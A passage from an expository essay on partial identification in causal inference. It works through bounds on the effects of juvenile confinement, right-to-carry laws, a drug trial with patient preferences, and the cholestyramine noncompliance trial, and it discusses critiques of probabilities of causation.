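Confinement can then reduce reoffending only among the 11% who were confined. Their reoffending rate was 77% and could have been at most 100% without confinement, so confinement lowered the rate for the whole population by at most 0.11 × 0.23, or about 0.03. It can increase reoffending only among the other 89%, where it could have raised the rate from 59% to as much as 100%, which adds at most 0.89 × 0.41, or about 0.36, to the rate for the whole population. The interval shrinks from [−0.55, 0.45] to [−0.03, 0.36].

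In the skimming model, judges confine the offenders they consider high risk, perhaps to punish them or to avoid looking soft. The model makes a monotone selection assumption, which is that under the same sentence, the confined group would reoffend at least as often as the released group. It follows that at most 77% of the released group would have reoffended if confined, and at least 59% of the confined group would have reoffended if released. The upper bound on the effect of confinement therefore falls to 0.77 − 0.59 = 0.18, the raw difference between the groups' reoffending rates, while the lower bound stays at −0.55.

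The skimming assumption lowers the upper bound on the share harmed much less, only from 0.45 to 0.41. It restricts the average rates in each group, but within a group, confinement may still help some people and harm others.

A monotone response assumption fixes the sign of the effect instead of restricting the choice. If confinement never causes anybody to reoffend, which is the monotonicity assumption used for the trial, the interval is −0.55 to 0. If it never prevents anybody from reoffending, the interval is 0 to 0.45, or 0 to 0.18 with skimming added. People can argue for either direction, since a residential programme may reform young people or introduce them to more experienced offenders.

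A weaker version of the assumption applies only to averages. In *Going beyond LATE*, Chen, Flores and Flores-Lagunes (2016) studied Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people. They assumed that training moves the average outcome of certain groups in one direction, though it could still move some individuals the other way.

### Comparing districts

An instrument is a variable that affects which treatment people get but has nothing to do with how they respond to it. Manski and Nagin used the court district as an instrument, assuming that young offenders in different districts respond to sentences in the same way but face judges with different sentencing habits. Each district's records then give an interval for the same effect, and the effect must lie in all of them. If one district gave −0.56 to 0.44 and another −0.45 to 0.55, the effect would have to be between −0.45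 and 0.44.

Here are the published intervals, as Tabarrok reports them, by number of earlier referrals.

| Assumption | No referrals | One | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sentencing | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| None | −0.48 to 0.52 | −0.65 to 0.35 | −0.65 to 0.35 |
| Outcome optimization | −0.02 to 0.50 | −0.03 to 0.26 | −0.04 to 0.13 |
| Outcome optimization and districts | 0.06 to 0.46 | 0.07 to 0.19 | 0.02 to 0.06 |
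| Skimming | −0.48 to 0.09 | −0.65 to 0.07 | −0.65 to 0.02 |
| Skimming and districts | −0.43 to 0.03 | −0.59 to −0.08 | −0.62 to −0.11 |

If we assume outcome optimization and use the districts, confinement increases reoffending in all three groups. If we assume skimming instead, it reduces reoffending among those with at least one earlier referral, possibly by a lot. Tabarrok concludes that the results depend much more on the assumptions about judges than on the data.

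Confinement can do damage on average even when judges choose the best sentence for each offender, because the average is over all offenders and these judges would confine only the few whom it helps.

In every column of the table, the two intervals that use the district assumption don't overlap. So outcome optimization, skimming and the district assumption cannot all be true, whatever one believes about judges. Without the district assumption, the intervals do overlap, and the records give no reason to reject either model.

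The first row offers some evidence for skimming. The raw difference of 0.18 drops to 0.09 or less when offenders with similar records are compared, so judges were evidently confining more of the people who were likely to reoffend anyway. This evidence isn't conclusive, because judges who expected confinement to work best on repeat offenders would produce the same pattern.

The district assumption is also open to doubt, because a city district and a rural one may differ in their young people, their police and the quality of their programmes. An outside checker can refute the assumption if the districts' intervals have no value in common, as *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (Manski, 2003) shows for instruments in general. Finding a common value does not prove the assumption true.

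Random assignment of cases to judges makes a more believable instrument. Jordan, Karger and Neal (2023), in *Heterogeneous Impacts of Sentencing Decisions*, used it to study 70,581 felony cases in Chicago. They found that incarceration greatly and lastingly reduced later charges among first offenders. Among repeat offenders, it reduced charges only in the short run, while they were locked up. These results are for marginal cases, where the sentence depended on the judge, so they don't show what would happen if a state confined everybody or nobody.

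*Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2025) objects to the popularity of such estimates, arguing that researchers answer a narrower, less relevant question because it has a precise answer. This objection seems too harsh when the policy under discussion would change only the marginal cases, for example by making sentencing slightly more lenient.

### The law of decreasing credibility

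In his 2003 book, Manski states the Law of Decreasing Credibility: "The credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the ..." The principle is easiest to apply when one set of assumptions includes another. Anyone who accepts both skimming and the district assumption also accepts skimming, so the wider interval, which requires only skimming, is at least as credible as the narrower one.

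Outcome optimization and skimming are not ranked against each other, since neither includes the other. In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, Manski (2011) accepts that credibility is subjective and that disagreements may never end when contradictory assumptions all fit the data. The two sides can at least both accept the no-assumption interval, and the steps after it show exactly where they disagree.

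### Gun laws: outcomes that are not yes or no

A right-to-carry law requires a state to let legal gun owners carry concealed guns if they meet fixed conditions. Researchers have argued for decades about whether such laws deter criminals or make crimes deadlier. The economist John Lott found that they reduce violent crime by 5% to 8%. Aneja, Donohue and Zhang later made apparently minor changes to the model and data, and found a negligible effect on murder and increases of 20% to 30% in other violent crimes. More recent studies mostly find that the laws increase violent crime.

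No-assumption bounds also work for crime rates, but they are as wide as the whole range of possible outcomes. Adams calculates them for aggravated assaults per 100,000 people in *Bounds Estimation*. If the rate could be anything from 0 to 100,000, the effect of a right-to-carry law lies between −76,334 and 23,666, a width of 100,000.

Adams then assumes that no state's rate would fall outside the range observed across states, which gives bounds of −625 to 334. This assumption matters because, as Lordan and Nobari (2025) warn in *Finite-Sample Non-Parametric Bounds*, using the extremes of a sample in this way can produce intervals that miss the true effect when outcomes are occasionally very large. Using a state's land area as an instrument narrows the bounds only slightly, to −613 to 323.

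The next step shows why derivations should be checked. Adams assumes that states with these laws would have less assault than other states if both had the same law, and reports bounds of −76 to 184. The raw difference between the two groups is −81, just outside that interval, which Adams takes as evidence that the states are not comparable. But the assumption would also hold, with equality, if the states were perfectly comparable, so it cannot rule out −81. As Adams states it, the assumption raises only the lower bound, just as skimming lowered only the upper one, and gives −81 to 334.

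### How similar are Virginia and Maryland?

Manski and Pepper (2018), in *How Do Right-to-Carry Laws Affect Crime Rates?*, took a different approach, based on how much crime rates could plausibly vary from one year or state to another. Their main case was Virginia, which adopted a right-to-carry law in 1989. Neighbouring Maryland did not. Manski and Pepper's 2015 working paper of the same title gives these murder rates per 100,000 people:

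| | 1988 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 7.75 | 8.81 |
| Maryland | 9.63 | 11.55 |

The missing number is Virginia's murder rate in 1990 without the law. There are three common ways to fill it in.

- If nothing else changed in Virginia after 1988, the rate would have been 7.75, and the law added 1.06 murders per 100,000.
- If Virginia would have matched Maryland in 1990, the rate would have been 11.55, and the law prevented 2.74.
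- If Virginia's rate would have risen by as much as Maryland's, by 1.92, it would have been 9.67, and the law prevented 0.86. Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate.

All three assumptions are exact equalities and fail for 1987 and 1988, when neither state had the law. Manski and Pepper replace them with bounded-variation assumptions, under which two rates can differ by at most a stated amount.

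Suppose Virginia's rate without the law would have been within 2 of its 1988 rate. It would then be between 5.75 and 9.75, so the law's effect is between −0.94 and 3.06. We can determine the sign of the effect only if we assume a limit below 1.06 instead of 2. If we assume that Virginia's rate would have been within 3 of Maryland's, the effect is between −5.74 and 0.26, and we can determine its sign only if we lower that limit below 2.74.

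Researchers can also combine these assumptions. If Virginia's rate without the law would have been within 2 of its 1988 rate and also within 2 of Maryland's 1990 rate, it must be between 9.55 and 9.75. The law then prevented between 0.74 and 0.94 murders per 100,000. (Manski and Pepper round most of the murder rates for this calculation and get the single value −1.2.)

This interval is suspiciously narrow. The two known rates, 7.75 and 11.55, are 3.80 apart, so if the two limits add up to less than 3.80, no rate can satisfy both. With limits of 2 and 2, the assumptions are close to contradicting each other, which is why the overlap is so small. Slightly larger limits would make the interval much wider. A checker who sees very narrow bounds should ask how close the assumptions are to contradicting each other.

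### Choosing the limits

Manski and Pepper set the limits using data from 1970 to 1988, when neither state had the law. Virginia's murder rate never changed by more than 2.0 from one year to the next and never differed from Maryland's by more than 2.7. The yearly changes in the two states never differed by more than 2.3.

They then estimated the law's effect on seven crimes for each year from 1990 to 2006. The table gives the results for murder and burglary in 2005, per 100,000 people, under four assumptions about what would have happened in Virginia without the law.

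| Assumption | Murder | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Close to its own 1988 rate, and at or somewhat below Maryland's rate | −3.7 to −1.1 | −250 to −213 |
| Same change since 1988 as Maryland | −2.0 | 112 |
| Change since 1988 within the largest past gap from Maryland's | −4.3 to 0.3 | −24 to 248 |
| "Middle ground" | −1.7 to −0.8 | 45 to 180 |

The law's estimated effect on burglary changes sign depending on the assumption. In the first row, Virginia's burglary rate without the law could have fallen from 813 in 1988 to no lower than 607 in 2005. The actual 2005 rate was 395, so under this assumption the law lowered it by at least 212. But burglary in Maryland, which had no such law, fell from 1,175 to 644 over the same years. If Virginia's rate had fallen by the same amount without the law, it would have been about 282, which suggests that the law increased burglary. Manski and Pepper point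 out that the burglary intervals in the first and third rows do not overlap, so at least one of these assumptions is wrong. They find the first hard to defend for years as late as 2005.

The middle-ground version uses a tighter limit on how far the changes in the two states could differ. It also assumes that Virginia would have had no more crime than Maryland, and that crime without the law would have been at or above its 1988 level until 1996 and at or below it from 1999. Under these assumptions, the law reduced murder and larceny in nearly every year but increased assaults after 1997. For most other crimes, the effect was generally negative in the 1990s and positive or undetermined later.

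I would not put much weight on those signs. The tighter limit is the 75th percentile of the past differences, so about a quarter of the comparisons before 1989 would have exceeded it. Those comparisons were also between consecutive years, while 2005 is 17 years after 1988, and two states can diverge widely in that time. A looser limit, such as the one in the table's third row, leaves the sign undetermined for nearly every crime except larceny.

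A firmer result is that the middle-ground assumptions contradict the very common assumption that the law has the same effect every year. A constant effect would lie in every year's interval. For robbery, one year's interval starts at 23.2 and another's ends at −78.2, so no single value lies in both. Of the seven crimes, only murder has a value that lies in every year's interval.

Manski and Pepper had less evidence for Maryland and Illinois, which adopted no such law in the period, and most of their intervals for those states include zero. They gave no confidence intervals for any state because the crime figures cover whole states instead of samples, and they saw no sensible way to treat American history as one random draw from many. Their intervals therefore reflect only uncertainty about identification.

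An outside checker can look up the crime figures, repeat the arithmetic and test each limit on the years before 1989, but nobody can test whether the same limit would have held if Virginia had never passed the law.

### Are wide intervals any use?

When Manski presented early results at a conference in 1988, the econometrician Jerry Hausman objected: "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point." Many economic consultants agree, according to Manski's 2011 paper.

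Governments, too, often give point estimates without ranges. In March 2010 the US Congressional Budget Office predicted that the health care bill then before Congress would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years, and gave no range. For the following decade it gave only a broad range, because the uncertainties were too great for a more precise estimate. Manski notes that it makes no sense to treat the forecast as uncertain only from the eleventh year.

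Manski replies to Hausman's complaint by arguing that a precise answer is no more credible than the assumptions behind it. A reader who doubts that judges sentence at random learns less from the precise Utah estimate of 0.18 than from the interval, which is at least true. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2018), Manski also finds little evidence that people in general cannot cope with uncertainty, as some claim. Another defence of point estimates is that a single number makes decisions simpler. Manski agrees but answers that it may also make them worse.

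I think this reply works as an argument about what researchers should report. It is less useful to a judge, who must either confine or release someone and can't do much with a range of −0.55 to 0.45. Manski offers decision-makers a separate rule, minimax regret, which picks the option that could fall least short of the best choice in the worst case.

A wide interval can still be enough to decide. Adams gives the example of a policy that is worth its cost only if its effect is larger than the upper bound, and so should be dropped. In Utah, outcome optimization alone implies that confining everybody would reduce reoffending by at most four percentage points in any of the three groups. If universal confinement had to reduce reoffending by five points to justify its cost, a legislator who accepted that model could reject the policy without knowing whether confinement helps or harms on average.

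## A drug trial: how many patients did the treatment harm?

A drug trial identifies only the share of patients the drug saves minus the share it kills, so it can't show what share the drug kills. Similarly, even if Utah's judges had sentenced at random, the records would not have shown what share of young people confinement harmed.

In *Personalized Decision Making*, Mueller and Pearl (2022) argue that records of what patients choose can help separate the two shares. In their invented example, researchers test a drug for a deadly disease on 2,000 women and 2,000 men, assigning it by coin flip. Once the drug is on sale, a survey records whether another 2,000 women and 2,000 men chose to take it and whether they survived.

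| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Trial, survived with the drug | 489 of 1,000 | 490 of 1,000 |
| Trial, survived without it | 210 of 1,000 | 210 of 1,000 |
| Survey, survived after choosing the drug | 378 of 1,400 | 980 of 1,400 |
| Survey, survived after avoiding it | 420 of 600 | 420 of 600 |

In the trial, the drug raises survival by about 28 percentage points in both men and women. The simple bounds, calculated from the risks of death with and without the drug, put the share harmed between 0% and 21% for each sex. After adding the survey data, Mueller and Pearl conclude that the drug would kill 21% of men and no women.

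### Sorting patients by what they would choose

Everyone in the trial would have preferred either to take the drug or to avoid it, but the researchers assigned treatment by coin flip and did not record these preferences. The survey shows how common each preference is and how people fare when they follow it. Combined with the trial, it also shows how people with each preference would fare if they did the opposite.

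In the survey, 49% of all men chose the drug and survived (980 of 2,000). In the trial, 49% of the men who got the drug survived. The men who would choose the drug account for all of these survivors, so none of the men who would avoid it could survive taking it. Similarly, 21% of all men in the survey avoided the drug and survived, and 21% of the men who didn't get it in the trial survived. So none of the men who would choose the drug could survive without it.

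The same subtraction for women completes the table.

| Group | Share of that sex | Survive with the drug | Survive without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who would choose the drug | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Men who would avoid it | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| Women who would choose the drug | 70% | 27% | 0% |
| Women who would avoid it | 30% | 100% | 70% |

The men and women who would choose the drug would all die without it, so it cannot harm them. It cannot harm the women who would avoid it either, because they would all survive if they took it. But 70% of the men who would avoid the drug would live without it and die if they took it. These men make up 21% of all men. The drug would save 49% of all men and 27.9% of all women.

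The 21% of men whom the drug would kill all avoided it in the survey, and the men who chose the drug and died would have died without it too. The drug therefore kills no men as long as they choose for themselves. Mueller and Pearl describe the 21% as a man's chance of dying because of the drug, but this is correct only for a man whose doctor gives it to him without knowing his preference.

### The general bounds

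Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, had already worked out the bounds for any trial and survey of this kind. Let r₁ and r₀ be the survival rates with and without the drug in the trial, and s the overall survival rate in the survey. Let k be the share of people in the survey who either took the drug and survived or avoided it and died. The share harmed then satisfies

max(0, r₀ − r₁, s − r₁, r₀ − s) ≤ harm ≤ min(r₀, 1 − r₁, 1 − k, k − (r₁ − r₀)).

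The terms that contain neither s nor k come from the trial alone. The survey adds four more.

| Term | Why it is a valid bound |
|---|---|
| s − r₁ | If more people survive by choosing than when everyone takes the drug, the extra survivors are people who avoid it and whom it would kill |
| r₀ − s | If more people survive when nobody takes the drug than when people choose, it must be killing some of those who choose it |
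| 1 − k | Anyone the drug would kill, but who would live without it, either took it and died or avoided it and survived |
| k − (r₁ − r₀) | Anyone the drug would save either took it and survived or avoided it and died, so it saves at most k, and the share harmed is the share saved minus the average effect |

For men, s is 0.70, so the lower bound s − r₁ is 0.21 and equals the upper bound r₀. For women, k and the average effect are both 0.279, so the last upper bound is zero.

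To prove that the bounds are sharp, Tian and Pearl sorted people into eight types, one for each combination of the two potential outcomes and the person's own choice. The shares of people in the eight types cannot be negative, must add up to one and must match the results of both studies. Finding the largest or smallest possible share harmed is a linear programming problem, and a computer program by Alexander Balke turned its solution into the formulas for the bounds.

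Tian and Pearl bounded three probabilities of causation. The probability of necessity and sufficiency is the share of people who would survive with the drug and die without it, or in other words the share saved. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that someone who took the drug and survived would have died without it. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that someone who avoided the drug and died would have survived with it. If a is the share of the survey who took the drug and survived, and d the share who avoided it and died, then

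(s − r₀)/a ≤ PN ≤ (1 − r₀ − d)/a

(r₁ − s)/d ≤ PS ≤ (r₁ − a)/d,

with any bound below 0 or above 1 replaced by 0 or 1. The share saved equals a × PN + d × PS, which connects the three. In the example, PN is 1 for both sexes, so everyone who chose the drug and survived owes their life to it. PS is 1 for women and 0 for men, so the drug would have saved all the women who avoided it and died, but none of the men.

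Lawsuits over toxic exposures use the probability of necessity to measure counterfactual harm among people who were exposed and fell ill. It is the chance that such a person would have stayed well without the exposure. If the exposure multiplies the risk of illness by RR and there is no confounding, this probability is at least 1 − 1/RR. Courts have often required RR to be above 2, which puts the minimum above one half. Tian and Pearl call this requirement a conservative reading of "more probable than not", since the true probability may be higher than the minimum.

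The survey also provides a quick test of monotonicity, the assumption that the drug never harms anyone. If the assumption holds, s must lie between r₀ and r₁. The data for men fail this test, because 70% of men survived in the survey and only 49% of those given the drug survived in the trial.

### Why the interval closed completely

Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that they chose the numbers to give clean point estimates. Two of their critics, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn, prove in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) that point estimates are possible only if the outcome of at least one of the two treatments is certain in each preference group. Kallus found the same condition for other characteristics. Two other critics, Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud, remark in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) that the men in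 the example were exceptionally good at avoiding whichever option would certainly kill them.

With less extreme numbers, the survey narrows the interval but doesn't reduce it to a single value. Dawid and Senn keep the trial rates at 0.49 and 0.21 but invent a survey in which 20% of people take the drug and survive, 50% take it and die, 10% avoid it and survive, and 20% avoid it and die. The share harmed then lies between 0 and 0.12, instead of between 0 and 0.21.

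When the bounds collapse to a single value, the two studies are also barely consistent with each other. The survival rate when every man takes the drug cannot be lower than the share of men who choose it and survive. In the example, both are exactly 49%. If someone repeated the two studies with new samples, sampling error alone would put the trial's rate below the survey's share about half the time, and then no causal model would fit both results exactly. The interval for Virginia's murder rate was suspiciously narrow for the same reason.

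The calculation also assumes consistency, which means that a person who chooses the drug fares exactly as they would if a trial assigned it. The trial and survey must also draw on similar populations with similar preferences. Dawid and Senn find this implausible. They cite a study of arthritis drugs in which some centres compared lumiracoxib with naproxen and others compared it with ibuprofen. The protocols were nearly identical, but patients who took lumiracoxib had different outcomes in the two sets of centres. A trial and a market survey would usually differ much more. Mueller and Pearl themselves note that taking part in a trial can create fears and expectations that change how patients respond.

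An example meant to show the value of such surveys illustrates the danger. In *Probabilities of Causation: Role of Observational Data* (Li and Pearl, 2022), 53% of vaccinated people and 48% of unvaccinated people in an invented trial escape a virus. The share of people whom the vaccine protects is therefore between 0.05 and 0.52. In a survey, 210 of the 660 people who choose the vaccine escape the virus, as do 90 of the 840 who decline it. Adding the survey data narrows the interval to between 0.33 and 0.41, and Li and Pearl conclude that the vaccine is effective.

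But the average effect is only 0.05, so the same data imply that the vaccine would cause between 28% and 36% of people to catch the virus. They also imply that about 95% of the people who chose the vaccine would have avoided the virus without it, although only 32% of them avoided it with the vaccine. A more likely explanation is that more of the virus was circulating during the survey, in which only 20% of people avoided it. The two studies would then not be comparable, and the narrow interval would not be valid. Applying the formulas would not reveal this problem, because the rates are logically compatible.

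Trial staff could remove much of this doubt by asking participants before the coin flip which treatment they would choose. The trial alone would then give all four survival rates for each sex. Researchers could also compare participants who wanted the drug and got it with people who chose it in the survey. If consistency holds and the populations match, the two groups should survive at the same rate.

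### Does a doctor need to know the share harmed?

Dawid and Senn mainly object that none of this should affect treatment. A doctor who knows only that a patient is a man should give him the drug, because 49% of men survive with it and 21% without it. No other rule based on the same information saves more lives.

Suppose instead that a doctor counts each death the drug causes as λ times as bad as a death it fails to prevent. The drug is then worth giving if

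share saved − λ × share harmed = (r₁ − r₀) − (λ − 1) × share harmed

is positive. With λ = 1, the share harmed drops out and the trial is enough. With λ = 3, a value Dawid and Senn use to represent "first, do no harm", the result for men is 0.28 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.14, so the doctor would withhold the drug. Only 21% of men would then survive instead of 49%, which Dawid and Senn find hard to call ethical. With the trial alone, the result could be anywhere from −0.14 to 0.28, and this doctor would not know what to do.

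The central disagreement is a moral one about λ. Dawid and Senn have a strong case when every bad outcome is a death and the doctor knows nothing about the patient's preference, because a patient choosing between two treatments has little reason to care whether the drug or the disease would kill him. Dawid and Senn also doubt that potential outcomes exist unless the world is deterministic, but their advice on treatment does not depend on this.

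Other critics have argued that any λ other than 1 is incoherent. In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) discuss an example by Gelman and Mikhaeil in which a person forced to play Russian roulette must choose between a gun with a 1/6 chance of death and one with a 1/7 chance. If lives saved by the safer gun count half as much as lives saved by the other, and the two outcomes are independent, the rule picks the more dangerous gun.

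Koch and colleagues apply the same numbers to a judge choosing between releasing a defendant and setting cash bail. About 86% of defendants would avoid rearrest with bail and 83% without it. If the outcomes with and without bail are independent, bail prevents rearrest for 14% of defendants and causes it for 12%. A judge who thinks causing a rearrest is twice as bad as failing to prevent one would choose release, which may be reasonable. Koch and colleagues prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice if the axioms apply to complete sets of potential outcomes rather than only to what actually happens.

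This answers the charge of incoherence, but the judge still can't tell which option to choose. The 12% figure assumes independence. If bail instead never causes a rearrest, it prevents one for about 2% of defendants, and the same judge should choose bail. In earlier work, Koch and Imai found that the expected value of a choice is point identified only if its score is a sum of terms that each involve one potential outcome. A score meets this condition only when it weighs harm and benefit equally, so anyone who wants to give harm extra weight will usually have to work with an interval.

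### Proving harm and ruling it out

Sarvet and Stensrud reply differently to Mueller and Pearl. They point out that a sharp lower bound above zero is enough to establish harm, without a point estimate. For men, the trial and survey together give a lower bound of 0.21. An analyst who avoids counterfactuals can reach the same conclusion by comparing average survival within each preference group, because the drug lowers survival by 70 percentage points among men who would choose not to take it.

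They prove that the two approaches always give the same answer about whether the data establish harm, provided the trial and survey can be combined. The sharp lower bound is the sum of the increases in risk across the groups in which the drug raises the risk of death, so it is above zero exactly when there is at least one such group.

The group comparison also leads to a better treatment rule. If doctors gave each man what he would choose, 70% of men would survive, against 49% if they treated everyone. Mueller and Pearl had hoped that researchers might find a biological marker for the men whom the drug would kill, and calculated that using it would raise survival to 70%. In their example, asking the men what they would choose gives the same survival rate. For women the best rule is to treat everyone, since 49% survive that way, against 40% if they choose for themselves. Dawid and Senn also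 recommend finding out the patient's preference where possible. But preferences may change once the results are public, and might then no longer predict who survives.

Mueller and Pearl compare counterfactuals to imaginary numbers, which they consider essential even for analysing real quantities. Sarvet and Stensrud answer that mathematicians have repeatedly found proofs that avoid imaginary numbers, and argue that counterfactual reasoning is likewise unnecessary for detecting harm.

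Comparing averages can detect harm but cannot rule it out. In Dawid and Senn's second survey, the drug raises average survival both among people who would choose it and among those who would avoid it, yet it could still kill up to 12% of people who would otherwise live. A developer who wants to certify that harm is below some limit therefore needs the upper bound.

### Narrowing the interval with patient characteristics

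Other characteristics can be used in the same way as preferences. In *Causes of Effects*, Mueller, Li and Pearl (2021) describe an invented survey of 700 patients in which 68% of those who took a drug recovered, against 54% of those who did not. Among women, 1 of 110 recovered with the drug and 13 of 120 without it. Among men, 313 of 354 recovered with it and 114 of 116 without it. The drug looks helpful overall only because most people who took it were men, who usually recover without it.

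If sex is the only factor that influences both the choice and recovery, the drug lowers the average recovery rate by about 10 percentage points. Using sex only to correct this average leaves a range of 0.10 to 0.40 for the share of patients harmed. Bounding the share separately for each sex and then averaging the bounds narrows the range to 0.10 to 0.11.

Kallus extends this method to many characteristics at once. Let μ₁(X) and μ₀(X) be the rates of good outcomes with and without treatment among people with characteristics X. The sharp bounds on the share harmed are the averages, over everyone in the population, of

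max(0, μ₀(X) − μ₁(X)) and min(μ₀(X), 1 − μ₁(X)).

In a simulation with seven characteristics, the interval runs from 0 to 0.5 when they predict nothing and shrinks to 0.25 as they become more predictive.

With real data, researchers must estimate the rates, and a careless search for people who do badly under treatment would find some by chance. Kallus therefore splits the data into parts, five in the simulation. For each part, machine-learning models fitted to the other parts predict who does worse under treatment. The method uses the recorded outcomes in that part to estimate how much worse those people do. It averages the results across the parts and adds a confidence interval.

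Bad predictions usually make these bounds wider instead of wrong. The lower bound is the average harm among people whom treatment hurts on average, as a share of the whole population. If the models pick the wrong people, the total can only be smaller, so the lower bound is still valid. The upper bound uses the smaller of two limits for each person, and picking the larger one by mistake only raises it. Kallus calls this property double validity. It requires correct estimates of either the chance of treatment or the outcome rates, and in a randomised trial the chance of treatment is known. The estimated range therefore contains the true bounds, apart from sampling error.

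Kallus applied the method to a French experiment that compared standard unemployment benefits with job counselling from public or private providers, and measured whether people found work within six months. Switching from private to public counselling had a slightly positive average effect, so without further information the lower bound on harm was 0. When Kallus used the participants' characteristics, the lower bound and its confidence limit both rose above 0. The switch would therefore leave some people unemployed who would have found work with a private counsellor. The same was true of replacing standard benefits with either kind of counselling.

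A policymaker could respond by giving each group the programme that works better for it on average. The lower bound on harm, compared with giving each group the other programme, would then be 0. The upper bound would usually stay above 0, because people with the same recorded characteristics can still respond differently.

### When there is only a survey

Sometimes nobody has run a trial, and a hidden factor influences both who takes a treatment and who survives. In *Bounding the Probabilities of Benefit and Harm through Sensitivity Parameters and Proxies* (Peña, 2023), the hidden factor is membership of a minority group, which the law forbids researchers to record. From survey data alone, the share of patients the treatment saved is between 0 and 0.79, and the share it harmed is between 0 and 0.22. If researchers could record group membership, these intervals would narrow to 0.30 to 0.42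 and 0 to 0.12.

Peña suggests using a proxy, a recorded variable that depends on the hidden one. In this example, the proxy is whether a person sought help for an unrelated illness in the past year. People who did are less likely to take the treatment, and less likely to survive whether or not they take it. Peña uses this pattern to derive limits on the survival rates a trial would have found. These limits narrow the interval for the share saved from [0, 0.79] to [0, 0.45].

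However, the proxy does not narrow the bounds on the share of patients harmed. It shows that the average effect is at most 0.33, but lowering the upper bound on harm would require knowing a minimum for that effect, so that upper bound stays at 0.22. Peña lowers it to 0.18 only by adding rough limits on how much survival could differ between the hidden groups.

In 70% of 100,000 simulated cases, proxies narrowed the interval for the share saved, by an average of 0.17 in those cases. Peña calls these bounds assumption-free because the data determine which formula applies. But the bounds require the hidden factor to have only two values, and the proxy to be unrelated to treatment and survival except through that factor. In the example, people who sought help for another illness might be in worse health, which would affect their survival directly and invalidate the narrower interval.

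## A cholesterol trial in which patients skipped their medicine

A trial can assign treatments at random, but it can't ensure that patients take them. People who skip a medicine may be sicker than those who take it, or may have had side effects, so comparing the two groups raises the same problem as the Utah sentencing records.

Balke and Pearl (1997), in *Probabilistic Counterfactuals*, worked out what a trial can still establish when patients skip their medicine. They did this by turning a statement about every possible causal model into a finite calculation. Their main example uses data on 337 patients from a trial that compared cholestyramine, a drug that lowers cholesterol, with a placebo. They counted a patient as having taken the drug if the patient consumed more than 50 units of it, and as having improved if the patient's cholesterol fell by at least 28 points.

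| | Placebo group | Drug group |
|---|---|---|
| Took the drug and improved | 0 | 0.473 |
| Took the drug and did not improve | 0 | 0.139 |
| Did not take the drug and improved | 0.081 | 0.073 |
| Did not take the drug and did not improve | 0.919 | 0.315 |

Only 61.2% of the drug group took the drug. Balke and Pearl wanted to know the average effect of taking it.

In the drug group 54.6% of patients improved, against 8.1% in the placebo group, a difference of 0.465. This is the effect of being assigned the drug, which many patients then skipped. Comparing the patients who took the drug with all those who did not gives 0.662, which would be the effect of taking the drug only if the two sets of patients were otherwise alike.

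### Sixteen kinds of patient

As in the earlier trials, hidden factors matter only through the type of patient they produce. Here a patient's type consists of whether they would take the drug under each assignment and how their cholesterol would respond with and without it.

Patients fall into four compliance types: those who never take the drug, take it only if assigned it, take it only if not assigned it, or always take it. They also fall into four response types, depending on whether they would improve only with the drug (helped), only without it (harmed), in both cases, or in neither. Combining these gives 16 types, and any causal model of the trial, however complicated, amounts to a list of the share of patients in each type.

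The calculation assumes that both groups have the same mix of types, which random assignment provides, apart from sampling error. It also assumes that the assignment affects cholesterol only through the drug taken, which is one reason the other group gets a placebo.

Each number in the trial's results is a sum of some of the 16 shares. For example, 0.919 of the placebo group neither took the drug nor improved. These patients must be people who take the drug never or only if assigned it, and who would not improve without it. Four types fit that description, so their shares add up to 0.919. The other results give seven similar equations. No share can be negative, and all 16 must add up to one.

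The average effect is the total share of the four helped types minus the total share of the four harmed types. Linear programming finds its smallest and largest possible values by minimising and maximising a weighted sum subject to linear equations and inequalities. Standard software solves a problem of this size instantly. The effect lies between 0.392 and 0.780.

Simple arithmetic gives the same interval in this trial. Nobody in the placebo group took the drug, so its 8.1% improvement rate is the share of patients who would improve without the drug. In the drug group, 47.3% took the drug and improved. Nobody knows how the 38.8% who skipped it would have responded, so the share who would improve if everybody took it is between 47.3% and 86.1%. Subtracting 8.1% from each end gives the interval.

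Less information gives a wider interval, and an extra assumption narrows it.

| What the analyst uses | Average effect | Width |
|---|---|---|
| The drug group alone | −0.212 to 0.788 | 1 |
| Only the effects of assignment on taking the drug (0.612) and on improving (0.465) | 0.077 to 0.853 | 0.776 |
| All the results | 0.392 to 0.780 | 0.388 |
| All the results, assuming the drug never harms anyone | 0.465 to 0.780 | 0.315 |

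In the worst case, 47.3% of patients would improve with the drug and 8.1% without it, and the lower bound is the difference, 39.2 percentage points. Merrouche and Wuillemin's *Good and Bas Cholesterol (p229)*, a programming tutorial on the trial, wrongly describes 39.2% as the share of patients who improved in the worst case.

The analyst can bound counterfactual harm with the same program by maximising the total share of the four harmed types instead. These are patients whose cholesterol would fall by at least 28 points without the drug but not with it. Their share lies between 0% and 8.1%, since only 8.1% of patients would improve without the drug.

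### When the linear program does better

The linear program is more useful when some patients in both groups don't follow their assignment. Balke and Pearl invent a trial in which 45% of the placebo group obtain the drug and 45% of the drug group don't take it. Nobody in the placebo group improves, while everyone in the drug group who takes the drug improves and nobody else does.

An analyst could use both groups to bound the improvement rate with the drug, bound the rate without it in the same way, and subtract. Manski and Nagin used court districts this way, and here the method gives an effect between 0.10 and 0.55. The linear program gives an effect of exactly 0.55.

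The program detects a contradiction that the separate bounds do not. In both groups, nobody who went without the drug improved, so anyone who would improve without it must be a patient who takes it whatever the assignment. But such a patient would have to improve on the drug, like everyone who took it in the drug group, and also fail to improve on it, like everyone who took it in the placebo group. No such patients can exist, so nobody would improve without the drug, and 55% would improve with it. Balke and Pearl admit that real patients would be very unlikely to behave like this.

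In another invented trial, the groups as assigned differ by 0.92, but the effect of taking the drug lies between 0.68 and 0.72. The usual comparison of groups as assigned can therefore give a figure outside the range of effects that the drug itself could have under the assumptions.

### A certificate for the bound

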